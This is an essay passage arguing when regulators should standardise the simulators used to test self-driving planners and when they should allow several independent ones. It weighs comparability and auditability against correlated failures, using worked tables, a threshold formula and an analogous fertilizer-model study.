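A common simulator makes results comparable. If each carmaker reports a collision rate from its own simulator, a regulator can't tell whether a low rate comes from a better planner or from easier simulated traffic. In tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, changing the neighbor model lowered the three best planners' scores by more than the differences between those scores.

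Pooling effort is also valuable, especially for rare behavior. Suppose ten companies each have 10,000 scenes and build their own simulators. About four of the ten simulators will lack a behavior that appears on average once in 10,000 scenes. If the companies combine their recordings to build a common simulator, the chance that it lacks the behavior is only about 0.005%, the same as the chance that all ten separate simulators lack it. In this case pooling doesn't make a universal omission any more likely, and it almost always provides the behavior to the companies whose own simulators would have lacked it.

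One repair to a common simulator can also reach everyone who uses it. A common simulator gets more scrutiny too, at least if its code is public. Wei and colleagues could audit NAVSIM's scorer because they had the code, but outsiders can't audit a carmaker's private one. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find in one ranking than in the interaction of many rankings.

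The repair helps only users who install it, and some published code still lets robots in Habitat slide along walls. Repairs also make new scores hard to compare with old ones, which gives users a reason to stay with a faulty version. Until someone finds the error, everyone who uses the simulator has it, as with the approved models for power grids.

### One good simulator or several worse ones

Consider ten carmakers who can either share a good simulator that mismodels 1% of situations or each build a worse one that mismodels 2%. Assume that a planner fails in exactly the situations its simulator mismodels, and that the worse simulators' errors are independent. In 10,000 situations, the results would be:

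| | One good simulator | Ten worse simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, counting each planner separately | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Situations in which at least one planner fails | 100 | 1,829 |
| Situations in which all ten fail | 100 | practically none |

The good simulator halves the number of failures, but all ten planners then fail in the same situations. Let $S$ be the harm that a joint failure adds beyond the harm of ten separate failures, measured in units of one failure. The total harm is $1{,}000 + 100S$ with the good simulator and 2,000 with the ten worse ones. The good simulator is better if $S$ is less than 10, which means a joint failure is less than twice as harmful as ten separate ones.

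In reality, the worse simulators would probably share some errors. If a fraction $c$ of their errors is common to all ten, variety is preferable only when:

$$S > \frac{10\,(0.02 - 0.01)}{0.01 - 0.02\,c}$$

| Share of the worse simulators' errors common to all ten | Variety is preferable if $S$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One quarter | 20 |
| Two fifths | 50 |
| Half or more | never preferable |

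At one half, the ten worse simulators have as many common errors as the good one has in total, plus the errors they don't share. Ten simulators that all use IDM could easily be in this position.

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, derived a similar rule for farms that rely on software to decide how much fertilizer to use. If many farms use the same model, its errors add up across the region. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the average squared errors of a better and a worse model. Let $\rho$ be the share of a model's error that is common to all its users, and $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance between the two models' common errors. With many farms, moving some of them to the worse model reduces the total harm if the weight $\lambda$ on regional harm satisfies:

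$$\lambda > \frac{r_2 - r_1}{2\,(\rho\, r_1 - \sigma_{12})}$$

As in the carmakers' example, the rule divides the loss of accuracy by the reduction in common error, and it applies only if that reduction is positive. Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal crops, with a limit on how much accuracy the farms could give up. A mixture of models reduced the calculated harm by 11 to 42% when the models' common errors were independent, by 1 to 16% when the correlation between those errors was 0.5, and by almost nothing when it was 0.95. These figures depend on an assumed weight for regional harm, so they illustrate the rule and don't measure actual damage.

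For crashes in separate places, $S$ is probably small. Ten cars that crash in ten cities because of a shared flaw do about as much damage as ten that crash for unrelated reasons, so one good simulator would usually be the better choice. Power grid operators routinely cope with the loss of one plant, but the loss of ten at once could exceed their reserves. $S$ could be very large there, and independent models could be worth having even if they are less accurate.

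Regulators can standardize some parts of a simulator and allow variety in others. Common scenario formats and public scoring code make results comparable and give outsiders something to audit. Neighbor models are a better place for variety, since the studies with SMART and the diffusion model ranked planners differently. A regulator could ask each carmaker for one result with the standard neighbors and another with neighbors that an independent team built from different recordings. The standard results could be compared across carmakers, and a large difference between a carmaker's two results would show where its planner depends on the standard neighbors.
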